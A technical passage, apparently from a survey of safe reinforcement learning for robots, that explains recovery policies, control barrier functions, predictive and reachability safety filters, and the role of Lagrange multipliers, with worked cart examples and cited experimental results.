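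Thananjeyan and colleagues took inspiration from this work but chose partial resets, because requiring the robot to return fully can be impractical or inefficient. An arm that has come too close to a wall halfway through a task usually needs to back away by only a few centimetres. Sending it to the starting position would take time and undo its progress. Some tasks are also hard to reverse once they are complete. *Leave no Trace* assumes that the robot can return from at least one state with maximum reward, which isn't true of a task such as pouring milk from a carton. A recovery policy only has to find a nearby state with lower risk. However, this approach leaves Recovery RL more dependent on human operators, because its algorithm still requires the environment to be reset after every violation or completed attempt, and on a physical robot a person or a machine has to do this.

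## How do barrier functions and other filters correct an action?

Recovery and reset policies replace the learner's action completely, while a safety filter can make a smaller change. If the learner proposes driving towards a wall at full speed, the filter may let the robot continue at a lower speed. To do this, the filter needs a rule for how fast the robot may approach danger and a way to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

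A filter acts only on the proposed action, so it works with any learner, including a Lagrangian one. In the studies below, however, the filtered task policies have no multiplier, so none of these designs combines a filter with a Lagrangian learner. Lagrangian learners again appear only as baselines.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative in safe states and negative outside them. A robot stays safe if h never decreases when it equals zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this rule to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. A filter that used only this rule would do nothing until the robot reached the edge of the safe set. Some later methods instead forbade any decrease in h, so a robot could never move closer to a wall, however far away it was.

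The modern condition lies between the two:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When the robot is far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero. The function h counts as a CBF only if, in every safe state, the motors can deliver at least one action that satisfies the condition.

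Consider a cart at x = 0.8 m on a track that ends in a wall at 1 m. The learner commands the cart's velocity u directly. Let h = 1 − x, the distance to the wall, and α = 2 per second. Then h = 0.2 and ḣ = −u, since moving forward shortens the distance. The condition becomes −u ≥ −2 × 0.2, so u may be at most 0.4 m/s. If the learner proposes 0.3 m/s, the filter passes it on. The filter cuts any proposal above 0.4 m/s, such as 1.0 m/s, to 0.4 m/s, so different proposals lead to the same executed action (action aliasing).

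The speed limit falls as the cart approaches the wall, from 1.0 m/s at 50 cm to 0.1 m/s at 5 cm. If the learner keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the gap shrinks from 20 cm to 2.7 cm after one second and 0.4 cm after two, but the cart never touches the wall. A larger α makes the correction later and sharper. With α = 10, the cart could travel at 1.0 m/s until it was 10 cm from the wall.

Most robots have several motors, so the action is a list of numbers and there are many ways to make it safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, made the barrier condition a constraint in a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough for real-time control. In its simplest form, the program finds the allowed action closest to the proposal:

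minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The term f(x) describes how the robot moves without any input, and g(x) the effect of the action. Together they give the robot's velocity through its state space, and the product of that velocity with ∇h, the gradient of h, is ḣ. For the cart, the solution is the smaller of u_prop and 2(1 − x).

Robots update their commands at fixed intervals, so many implementations use a discrete-time form:

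h(x_{k+1}) ≥ βh(x_k), with 0 ≤ β < 1

Here k counts control steps, and β is the share of the safety margin that must remain after one step. With steps of 0.1 seconds and β = 0.8, the cart's gap must stay at or above 0.16 m. The cart may therefore move 0.04 m, which again gives a limit of 0.4 m/s. The continuous condition can be dangerous when updates are slow. If the cart held 0.4 m/s for a full second, it would hit the wall after half a second. The discrete form accounts for the length of the step, but for most robots the optimization problem is then no longer a quadratic program and is harder to solve.

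### When the learner controls acceleration

Motors usually produce force, so many learners control acceleration instead of velocity. The cart's distance to the wall then changes at a rate of −v, where v is its current speed. The new action affects this rate only later, so the filter cannot use the original condition to choose between actions.

Ames and colleagues solve this with an exponential CBF, which applies the barrier idea twice. The quantity ν = ḣ + p₁h must stay non-negative, which for the cart is the same kind of speed limit as before. The filter then treats ν as a barrier of its own and requires ν̇ ≥ −p₂ν. With p₁ = p₂ = 2, the limit on the cart's acceleration a is:

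a ≤ 4(1 − x) − 4v

At x = 0.8 m and 0.3 m/s, this gives a ≤ −0.4 m/s². The cart must already brake, even though its speed is still below the old limit of 0.4 m/s. The guarantee also requires the cart to start within that limit, so it doesn't cover a cart that starts 20 cm from the wall at 1.0 m/s.

The motors may be too weak to do what the filter requires. Suppose the cart can brake at no more than 2 m/s². At 0.8 m from the wall and 1.6 m/s, it is at the speed limit, and the condition requires braking at 3.2 m/s². The quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the cart in 0.64 m. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) list this problem and the difficulty of finding a suitable h as notable challenges for CBFs. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives checks for robots with linear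 dynamics, such as this cart. An engineer can run them in advance to find where a solution exists and how to choose the last constant, here p₂.

Another approach is to build the braking limit into h. Ames and colleagues choose an emergency manoeuvre and define h as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it started that manoeuvre now. For the cart and full braking:

h = (1 − x) − v²/4

In the state that had no solution before, h is now 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16 m. With α = 2, the condition requires braking at only 1.6 m/s², which the cart can do. A solution always exists because full braking keeps h constant. For a more complicated robot, the filter must simulate the manoeuvre and work out how the clearance changes with every state variable, which requires a lot of computation as the number of variables grows.

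### Checking a backup plan at every step

A predictive filter also relies on an emergency manoeuvre but needs no formula for h. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe the basic version, model predictive shielding:

1. The filter simulates one step with the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates a backup policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the backup policy brings the robot to a known safe set, such as standing still, without a failure on the way, the robot executes the proposal.
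4. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

When a proposed action fails the check, the backup policy is still safe to use, because the filter accepted the previous action only after confirming that the backup would work from the resulting state. If the backup works from the starting state and the model is accurate, the robot therefore always has a safe action available.

Suppose the cart is again 0.8 m from the wall at 1.6 m/s, and the learner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The cart would travel 0.165 m, reach 1.7 m/s and need another 0.72 m to stop. The total of 0.89 m is more than the 0.8 m available, so the filter rejects the proposal and the cart brakes. This filter predicts whether the backup could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action, while the look-ahead of Yang and colleagues predicts whether the task policy would lead the robot into danger.

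The backup policy limits how much the filter can permit. If the backup policy brakes weakly, or can bring the robot to only a few safe states, the filter has to intervene early and often. If the model's maximum error is known, the filter can simulate every state the robot might reach and require all of them to be safe, which makes it even more cautious.

Predictive filters can also make small corrections. One version, which Hsu and colleagues call a tube MPC filter, searches at each step for a plan that ends in the safe set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. This search takes much more computation than testing one fixed backup.

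### The largest safe set

A robot can be doomed before anything has gone wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that hasn't hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Reachability analysis finds the largest set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure. It starts from a margin function g(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states, and works backwards in time:

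V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

In this equation, f gives the next state, and d is any disturbance within known bounds, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model. V is the smallest margin the robot would ever have if it chose the best actions and the disturbances were as bad as possible. The computer repeats the calculation until V stops changing. The largest safe set contains exactly the states where V is zero or more.

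The basic reachability filter executes a proposed action if V would still be non-negative afterwards, even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise it uses the action that keeps V highest. In theory, no safe filter can permit more actions, and the task policy can still reach the best performance that safety allows. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion points. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 24 variables for joint angles and speeds alone.

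This filter takes over at the last possible moment. If the task policy keeps driving the robot towards the boundary, control can alternate between the two policies, and Hsu and colleagues warn that this can cause chattering and erratic motion. Recovery policies that hand back control too early have the same problem. A CBF filter intervenes earlier and slows the robot gradually, so the motion is smoother. In the first cart example, it limits a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s whenever the cart is within half a metre of the wall.

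Small corrections also require more information than switching does, because the filter must compute how much safer one action is than another, not only whether an action leads to a safe state. When V is smooth enough, it can serve as a CBF, combining gradual corrections with the largest safe set.

### A filter that also brings the robot back

*Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde et al., 2025) extends the reachability filter to the reset problem. The robot must avoid failure and also be in a chosen target region when the episode ends. The reach-avoid value function depends on the state and the time left. It is non-negative when the robot can still reach the target by the deadline without failing on the way, whatever the disturbance. At the start of an episode, most safe states meet this condition, but the set of states that do shrinks towards the target as time runs out.

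The filter treats this value function as a time-varying barrier:

∂V/∂t + min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(V)

As before, the filter picks the allowed action closest to the proposed one. The learner can move freely while plenty of time remains, and the corrections then steer it to the target region. The value function of an ideal reachability problem is not differentiable everywhere, so it does not meet the usual definition of a CBF. Begzadić and colleagues prove that a weaker definition is enough and that a permitted action exists at almost every state and time in the set. They assume known dynamics, bounded disturbances and a target region where the robot can safely stay.

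They tested the filter in simulation on a cart that has to swing up a pole. The cart must not go too far to either side, and a forbidden range of pole angles leaves only one direction for the swing. At the end of each 15-second episode, the system had to be almost at rest in a narrow part of the track. The learner was SAC without a multiplier, and the results are averages over five seeds:

| Training method | Unsafe trajectories | Ends in the target region? |
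|---|---|---|
| SAC without a filter | 99.437% | No |
| SAC with an avoid-only filter | 0.563% | No |
| SAC with the reach-avoid filter | 0.070% | Yes |
| The same, with each episode starting where the last one ended | 0.000% | Yes |

Rewards over the first 10 seconds were similar for all four. The avoid-only filter was nearly as safe as the reach-avoid version, whose main benefit is therefore that it returns the system to the target. Unlike the reset policy in *Leave no Trace*, the reach-avoid filter doesn't have to get stuck to learn which states are irreversible. However, it needs a model of the system from the start, and this task has only four state variables, few enough for an exact computation. Begzadić and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy still needs the filter when it runs.

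### What goes wrong on a real robot

| Filter | What the engineer must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| CBF | Dynamics, and a function h that allows for motor limits | No action satisfies the condition |
| Predictive | Dynamics, a backup policy and a known safe set | A weak backup causes constant interventions |
| Reachability | Dynamics, the failure set and a bound on disturbances | Too many state variables; chattering at the boundary |
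| Reach-avoid | The same, plus a target region where the robot can stay | Too many state variables |

All four are also vulnerable to model error. Suppose the velocity-controlled cart has a line it must not cross instead of a wall. If the track slopes so that the cart moves 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, and the learner keeps pushing forward, the cart ends up 5 cm past the line. It stops there because h is negative and the barrier condition requires a command of at least 0.1 m/s backwards. Ames and colleagues count this pull back towards the safe set as a practical advantage of CBFs, but it limits the violation without preventing it. If the engineer knows that the error is at most 0.1 m/s, the filter can subtract that amount from the command limit. At x = 0.8 m, the filter then allows a command of at most 0.3 m/s, and the cart never crosses the line.

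Delay has a similar effect. If a position reading is 0.1 seconds old and the cart is moving at 1 m/s, the real gap is 10 cm smaller than the gap the filter uses. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning and control for robots, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the practical requirements for a filter. The filter must also finish its calculation before the next control deadline and have a fallback for when the optimisation finds no answer.

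### Learning the model behind the filter

A robot that learns on hardware often has no accurate model at first, so some designs learn one during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that make a prediction and estimate its uncertainty. The engineer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely.

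The filter works much like model predictive shielding. For each proposed action, the model predicts one step under the learner and then many steps under the backup. At every step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the robot's state with very high probability. The proposal passes if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the backup brings the robot into the invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per step in most tasks. Their method calculates the ellipsoids directly, whereas checking such a small probability by random simulation, with 99% confidence, would take about 460,000 samples per decision.

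The policy trains without the filter in the learned model, where violations do no damage. The filter applies only when the policy acts in the real environment, which in these experiments was also a simulation.

At the end of training, the filtered agent had an estimated safety probability of 1.000 in all ten tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian learner without a filter, reached 1.000 in one task, 0.81–0.91 in three and less than 0.15 in six. PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller or invariant set, so the filtered agent's advantage reflects that extra knowledge as well as the filter. Two predictive filters with exact models and no noise were also safe in every task. Among the methods that reached full safety, the filtered agent had the best or joint-best return in seven tasks. However, in a task that required the cart to keep a pole upright while moving, its return was 30.7, compared with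 171.0 for the less safe PPO-Lagrangian.

The perfect scores need two qualifications. First, the agent violated limits early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. The theoretical guarantee applies only after that point, but a physical robot needs protection most during those first attempts. Second, in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the filter intervened at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but never moved under the learner's control, so the safety score there reflects only the backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots need better backup controllers and larger invariant sets.

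### A filter that loosens as its model improves

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, present Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns both the task policy and the filter. It needs some initial data and a definition of failure, but no supplied backup controller. It trains a group of neural networks to predict the robot's movements. The filter treats situations where the networks disagree as uncertain and avoids them, just as it avoids failures. As the robot collects data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits more actions.

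The filter's form builds on *Safety filters for black-box dynamical systems by learning discriminating hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which points out that a filter needs only a constraint on the action in each state, whichever function the constraint comes from. The constraint has the form w·a ≥ b, where w is a direction and b is an offset. For the velocity-controlled cart at 0.8 m, w = −1 and b = −0.4.

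Learning w and b separately is wasteful, because doubling both gives the same constraint. Eisele and colleagues instead have the filter output a single vector z of length at most 1:

w = z/‖z‖ and b = (2‖z‖ − 1)‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. The direction of z determines which actions the filter favours, and its length determines how strict the filter is. For a single action between −1 and 1, z = −0.3 gives a ≤ 0.4, as in the cart example. Training takes place inside the learned model. It rewards the filter for every step in which the system stays safe and within the well-understood region, and penalises it heavily when the system leaves. A smaller penalty on the length of z discourages unnecessary restrictions.

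Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation with ten seeds. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal without breaking limits on its position and the pole's angle, and Dyna-SAuR failed at most once during training. In Walker, a two-legged body with 17 state variables and six actions had to walk fast without tipping too far. In both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian, the original hyperplane method and a similar model-based learner without a filter. Dyna-SAuR started with some initial data, and PPO-Lagrangian and the hyperplane method trained for the same number of steps as that data contained before their failures were counted.

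Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the other safe methods in CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian in Walker. The unfiltered learner earned more than Dyna-SAuR in both tasks. The filter loosened as intended in CartPole, where the goal lay far outside the initial data. In Walker, the well-understood region grew less and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation. Learning w and b directly did not produce a reliable filter in CartPole. Without the penalty on strictness, the filter remained safe but the policy earned less.

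### Why a yes/no classifier gives poor corrections

Some limits are hard to write as a distance. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, a person can easily tell from a camera image whether the sweets have spilled, but not how close they are to spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies filters for such cases. A neural network compresses the camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and a second network learns a margin function from images that people have labelled as safe or failed. The filter then computes a reachability value from that margin.

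A network trained only to separate safe from failed images tends to give all safe states nearly the same high value and all failures nearly the same low value. Suppose the cart's h were +1 everywhere in front of the wall and −1 beyond it. At 0.8 m, with 0.1-second steps, moving at either 0.1 or 1.0 m/s would leave h at +1, so both speeds would look equally safe. At 0.95 m, the filter would forbid 1.0 m/s. Although this filter uses the barrier condition, it would intervene only when the next step would take the cart past the wall.

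Nakamura and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the value function can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

The constants L_V, L_ℓ and L_f measure how sharply the value function, the margin function and the dynamics can change with a small change in state, and γ is the discount factor. The theorem requires γL_f to be less than 1 and shows that, under these conditions, a smoother margin function guarantees a smoother value function. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that every steep margin function makes a bad filter, so that part of the argument depends on the experiments.

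The LatentCBF method makes the margin function smoother without requiring more labels. During training, a penalty keeps the function's slope near a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed examples. LatentCBF also trains the value function on actions from both the safety policy and the task policy. If it were trained only on the safety policy's actions, the value function would give poor estimates for the task policy's actions, which the filter has to check.

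In a simulated driving task, the unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 41% of runs, and every filter raised this to at least 97%. With the smoother margin function, LatentCBF's small corrections changed the action by 1.1 units on average when it intervened, 45% less than the 2.0 units for a switching filter. With the ordinary classifier, LatentCBF's average was 1.3 units, only 13% less than the switching filter's 1.5. The difference was larger with the smoother function partly because the switching filter made larger changes with it. LatentCBF's best result of 1.1 was about a quarter smaller than the switching filter's best of 1.5.

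The result on a physical robot arm is clearer. The arm tried to lift the bag 20 times from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Last-moment switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Small corrections, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only LatentCBF helped the arm complete more lifts. All its stalls came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not encountered in training. LatentCBF has no formal guarantee because the latent state, the model and the value function are learned approximations.

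The task policy in this test had already finished training, and Nakamura and colleagues assume that it stays fixed while the filter learns from its actions. A policy that is still learning proposes different actions over time, so the filter would need new training data to stay accurate.

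## What does a Lagrange multiplier add once violations are blocked?

If an intervener blocked every violation, measured cost would stay at zero, the multiplier λ would fall to zero, and the Lagrangian learner would simply maximise reward. A multiplier can therefore matter only if the intervener misses some violations, if λ penalises something the intervener does not check for, or if λ penalises the actions the learner proposes rather than those the robot executes.

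### SQRL prices the risk of proposals

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. It is a true pairing and trains in two phases. In the first, the robot practises an easier version of the task where failures do no harm, and SQRL learns a policy and a safety critic. The critic uses the same equation as the one in Recovery RL. In the second phase the robot learns the harder target task, and the critic's estimate becomes part of the learner's objective. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the policy maximises

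E[ r(s, a) + λ(ε − Q_risk(s, a)) ]

where ε is the highest acceptable failure probability. λ responds to the average estimated risk of the actions the policy proposes, before any rejection, so it can stay high even if the robot never falls.

The filter rejects candidate actions whose estimated risk exceeds the same ε and chooses among the rest according to how likely the policy was to pick them. In the experiments, falling back on the least risky candidate usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode.

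Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted failure probability below ε. Their assumptions include an exact critic, first-phase data that cover everything the robot meets later, and a safe action in every safe state. The guarantee comes entirely from rejecting risky actions, so it would also hold for a policy trained without a multiplier. In theory, then, λ adds nothing to SQRL's safety. It can contribute only when the critic makes errors or through its effect on learning.

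All the results come from simulation. A point robot that could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell 1% of the time. A four-legged Minitaur that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and plain SAC fell about three times as often. A five-fingered hand turning a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, though SAC was better at turning it. The SAC baseline had no safety critic, so it lacked both the multiplier and the filter, and comparing against it cannot separate their effects.

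*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) also combines a safety filter with a Lagrange multiplier. Its critic deliberately overestimates the risk of each action. The robot resamples actions until one has an estimated risk below the threshold, and the multiplier weights the same estimate as a penalty in the policy's updates.

### The safety editor puts the multiplier in the intervener

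Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, use two policies that act one after the other at every step. The task policy proposes an action. The editor sees the state and the proposal and outputs a change Δ, and the robot executes

a_exec = clip(a_prop + 2Δ)

Clipping keeps each motor command within its range, such as −1 to 1. The factor of 2 lets the editor reverse a proposal completely, since an edit of −1 turns full speed forwards (1) into full speed backwards (−1).

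The task policy maximises Q(s, a_exec), the expected future reward of the edited action. The editor minimises

max(0, Q(s, a_prop) − Q(s, a_exec)) + λC(s, a_exec)

where C is the expected future cost. The first term is the reward lost through the edit, and it is zero if the edit loses none. Suppose a proposal promises a reward of 10 at a cost of 2. A mild edit would give 9.5 at a cost of 0.5, and a strong edit 8 at a cost of 0.1. With λ = 1, the totals are 2 for no edit, 1 for the mild edit and 2.1 for the strong one, so the editor prefers the mild edit. With λ = 10 they are 20, 5.5 and 3, and it prefers the strong one.

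λ rises when the violation rate after editing exceeds the budget. The task policy's own objective contains no multiplier, so this is not a true pairing in the strict sense. It comes close, because whenever an edit loses reward, the editor is in effect maximising reward minus λ times cost. The editor is itself a Lagrangian learner that corrects another policy's proposals. It also relaxes once violations fall below the budget, because λ then falls and riskier actions get through. That behaviour suits a soft cost better than a hard limit.

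The editor predicts its correction in one pass through a neural network, while some other learned correctors calculate theirs at every step. One of these is the Unrolling Safety Layer, which uses gradient descent to shift the action towards lower predicted cost. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, gives its formula. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) introduced the layer and combined it with safety optimisation during training, but the correction itself needs no multiplier in the task learner.

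Yu and colleagues tested their editor on 12 simulated navigation tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine seeds each. The budget allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual allowance for the navigation tasks. Their score is task performance relative to unconstrained SAC, multiplied by the ratio of the permitted violation rate to the actual one, with that ratio capped at 1. A method that meets the budget and performs as well as SAC scores 1. The editor averaged 1.10. The best baseline, a single Lagrangian SAC policy with a network twice the size, averaged 0.67, and SAC averaged 0.03.

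Part of the gap reflects how fast the methods learn. On the navigation tasks, the editor averaged about 1.12 and the single policy about 0.74. After ten million steps, the averages were 1.04 and 0.89, measured relative to SAC's performance at that point. Two box-pushing tasks account for about two thirds of the remaining difference.

Both methods adjust a multiplier λ by the same rule, so this comparison isolates the effect of splitting the policy in two. It supports giving each aim its own policy, but it doesn't show that a design can work without λ, since no version of the editor fixed λ or left it out.

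Plots of the robots' paths suggest why the split helped. The single policy learned early to avoid the obstacles and then stayed in a small region, so it took a long time to find the goal. With the editor, the robot kept exploring between the obstacles because the editor redirected unsafe moves. But both policies in the split start from scratch, so the robot has to collide to learn about collisions. Yu and colleagues consider the method most useful for training in simulation, or where something else protects the robot from damage.

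### BLAC keeps a backup for conflicts

*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) presents BLAC, which combines Lagrangian learning with a separate safety mechanism but relies mainly on the learner for safety. BLAC trains a SAC learner under two kinds of condition. The barrier condition is the discrete-time CBF rule, h(x') ≥ βh(x). The other uses a control Lyapunov function, here a learned estimate of future distance from the goal, which must shrink by a fixed fraction at each step.

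For states sampled from memory, a model predicts the next state x' under the current policy's action. The algorithm then computes the shortfall from the barrier condition:

g = max(0, βh(x) − h(x'))

The policy minimises

−(expected reward) + λE[g] + (ρ/2)E[g]²

plus two matching terms for the Lyapunov condition, which has its own multiplier. The squared term makes this an augmented Lagrangian. It penalises large shortfalls even while λ is small, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes the effect as a more aggressive push towards policies that meet the constraints.

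Because g is never negative, its average is zero only if the condition holds at every sampled state. For the same reason, λ can never fall, as with a budget of zero. ρ also grows by a constant factor at every update. If the straight path to the goal leads through an obstacle, the two conditions conflict, so at least one shortfall stays above zero and its multiplier keeps growing.

The backup controller is meant to handle such conflicts. It solves a quadratic program that keeps the action close to a chosen nominal action, favours progress towards the goal and imposes the barrier conditions. When no action satisfies all the conditions, a slack variable allows a violation but penalises it. In a task where a wheeled robot drives around obstacles, the backup takes over when the robot is stuck beside one. The learner resumes once the robot has moved well away or a time limit has passed. In a car-following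 task, the backup takes over when the controlled car gets too close to the car behind. The backup does not check actions at other times, so only the learner and its multipliers then keep the robot or car from colliding.

In simulations with ten seeds, BLAC had far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian and three other methods, none of which used barrier functions. Zhao and colleagues show these results only as curves. They did not test BLAC without the barrier multipliers or without the backup. They did test it without the Lyapunov condition and its multiplier. This version earned less reward or took longer to earn it, but in the car task its violations dropped to zero just as quickly.

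Of the comparisons described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a multiplier when a working safety mechanism already intervenes, but its multiplier penalizes slow progress rather than danger. The backup's objective also contains a progress term. If the reduced version dropped that term too, the difference in results can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

Zhao and colleagues wrote the barrier functions by hand and supplied an approximate model of each system. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* notes that such designs need less optimisation while the robot runs, but depend on learned functions that must remain valid beyond the training data.

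### The case against the multiplier

Thananjeyan and colleagues left the multiplier out of Recovery RL because they expect conflicting aims to harm the task policy. When a separate policy handles danger, any standard algorithm can also train the task policy without modification. Leaving the multiplier out has theoretical support from Oh and colleagues, who prove that a learner can ignore safety while training with a safety filter and still reach the best performance that safety allows.

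The multiplier can also be hard to tune. For the plain Lagrangian baseline in the Recovery RL experiments, the best starting value of λ ranged from 10 to 5,000 across tasks. Some of this spread comes from differences in reward scale, because λ converts risk into reward. In two navigation tasks the reward was minus the distance to the goal, about −50 per step at the start of an episode, while in the block-lifting tasks it was −1 per step. But the two navigation tasks had different best values, 5,000 and 1,000, even though they used the same reward. If the multiplier had adapted quickly, its starting value would have mattered much less.

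### The case for keeping it

The most straightforward use of a multiplier is to penalize soft costs that the filter doesn't cover. None of the designs above tests this. In SQRL, the multiplier and the filter act on the same failures, and the safety editor's multiplier penalizes the collisions the editor tries to prevent. BLAC's condition on progress comes closest to a separate quantity.

Filters also miss some dangerous actions. If a learner proposes 100 dangerous actions an hour and the filter misses 2% of them, two get through. If a penalty reduces the proposals to ten, an average of 0.2 an hour get through. This assumes that the filter misses the same share in both cases, which is doubtful when the filter and the penalty rely on the same critic. In SQRL, a dangerous action that the critic wrongly rates as safe passes the filter and also carries almost no penalty. A multiplier based on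 recorded falls would at least respond to accidents the critic failed to predict.

In *SafeExplorer*, a simulated Ant fell far less often with a multiplier alone than with an unreliable recovery policy alone. This suggests that a penalty matters more when the recovery policy or safety filter is weak, but the experiment did not include a learner with both a multiplier and a recovery policy.

Every intervention has a drawback, even when it reliably prevents a violation. SQRL's fallback, for example, usually sacrifices the rest of the episode's reward, so a policy that proposes acceptable actions itself can also do better at the task. Such a policy may also remain safer if the filter is later removed, whereas a learner that was never penalized for dangerous actions has no reason to avoid them.

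### What the direct comparisons isolate

To isolate the multiplier, an experiment would train two learners under the same intervener, one with λ and one without. Thananjeyan and colleagues came close. Their Lagrangian baseline, SQRL and Recovery RL all used SAC and the same pretraining data. Together with unconstrained SAC, they fill four of six possible combinations:

| Intervener | No multiplier | Multiplier |
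|---|---|---|
| None | Unconstrained SAC | Lagrangian relaxation |
| Rejection of risky actions | No test | SQRL |
| Recovery policy | Recovery RL | No test |

Lagrangian relaxation here is a plain Lagrangian learner that uses λ to weight the critic's risk estimate. SQRL is the same learner with the same starting λ, plus a filter that rejects risky actions, so comparing the two shows the filter's effect. Unconstrained SAC and Lagrangian relaxation differ in both the multiplier and the critic, and neither has a mechanism that blocks or replaces actions.

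Recovery RL has a better ratio of successes to violations than SQRL, but this doesn't show whether the multiplier helps, because the two methods differ in both how they intervene and what objective they optimize. A recovery policy can move a robot away from danger, while rejection can only choose among actions the task policy suggests. That difference alone might explain the result. Running SQRL's filter without λ would have shown the multiplier's effect much more clearly.

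The more recent *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) applies one type of filter, Acc-CBF-QP, to policies with and without safety training. The filter is added only after training. It first computes the motor torques that the policy's command would produce. A quadratic program then finds joint accelerations that stay close to that command and respect limits on joint position, speed, torque and the distance between body parts. One version of the program measures closeness in torque and the other in acceleration.

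The filter also estimates outside forces and model errors from the robot's sensors and compensates for them. If the remaining acceleration error is at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ divided by the filter's gain. With δ = 2 rad/s² and a gain of 20 per second, the excess is at most 0.1 rad/s.

The team tested the filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm, using a reaching policy trained without regard to safety. In normal use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove it past a joint limit and triggered a shutdown. Adding the filter prevented the shutdown.

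On the H1 humanoid, they used a walking policy trained with Constraints as Terminations, a method that randomly ends training episodes after violations so that the policy loses future reward. It has no multiplier, so neither robot offers a true pairing. The physical H1 broke its limits this many times per second:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
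| Torque | 8.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The walking policy was trained to respect torque limits, but without the filter it broke them about nine times a second on the real robot and three times a second in simulation. The filter stopped all of these violations. It did little to prevent joint-speed violations, which the safety training had not covered. Muraccioli and colleagues think a delay in estimating the force when a foot hits the ground probably contributed to these remaining violations. A multiplier could help an imperfect filter by adding a cost on joint speed during training, which might have reduced them, but the study did not try this.

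Another simulation test shows that a filter's protection can be narrow. Under aggressive speed commands, the unfiltered policy broke a joint or collision limit in every trial, after a median of 2.6 seconds. Both versions of the filter prevented these violations, but the robot fell in every trial instead, after a median of about three seconds. The quadratic program had no limit on falling, so staying upright depended on what the policy had learned.

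The policy without safety training ran on the arm, and the safety-trained policy ran on the humanoid. Because the robots, tasks and limits differed, the study can't show whether safety training still helps once a filter is in place. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest using the filter during training as a next step. They suspect that adding it early would restrict exploration too much, and that adding it after safety training had removed most violations would change little.

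### Settings that tie the two parts together

SQRL uses ε both as the filter's threshold for each action's risk and as the multiplier's budget for average risk. If half of the policy's proposed actions have no risk and half have a risk of 0.2, the average risk is 0.1, which equals the default ε. λ therefore stops rising, even though the filter would reject half of the proposals. An engineer who wanted fewer interventions would need to set the multiplier's budget below the filter's threshold, but SQRL has no separate setting for the budget.

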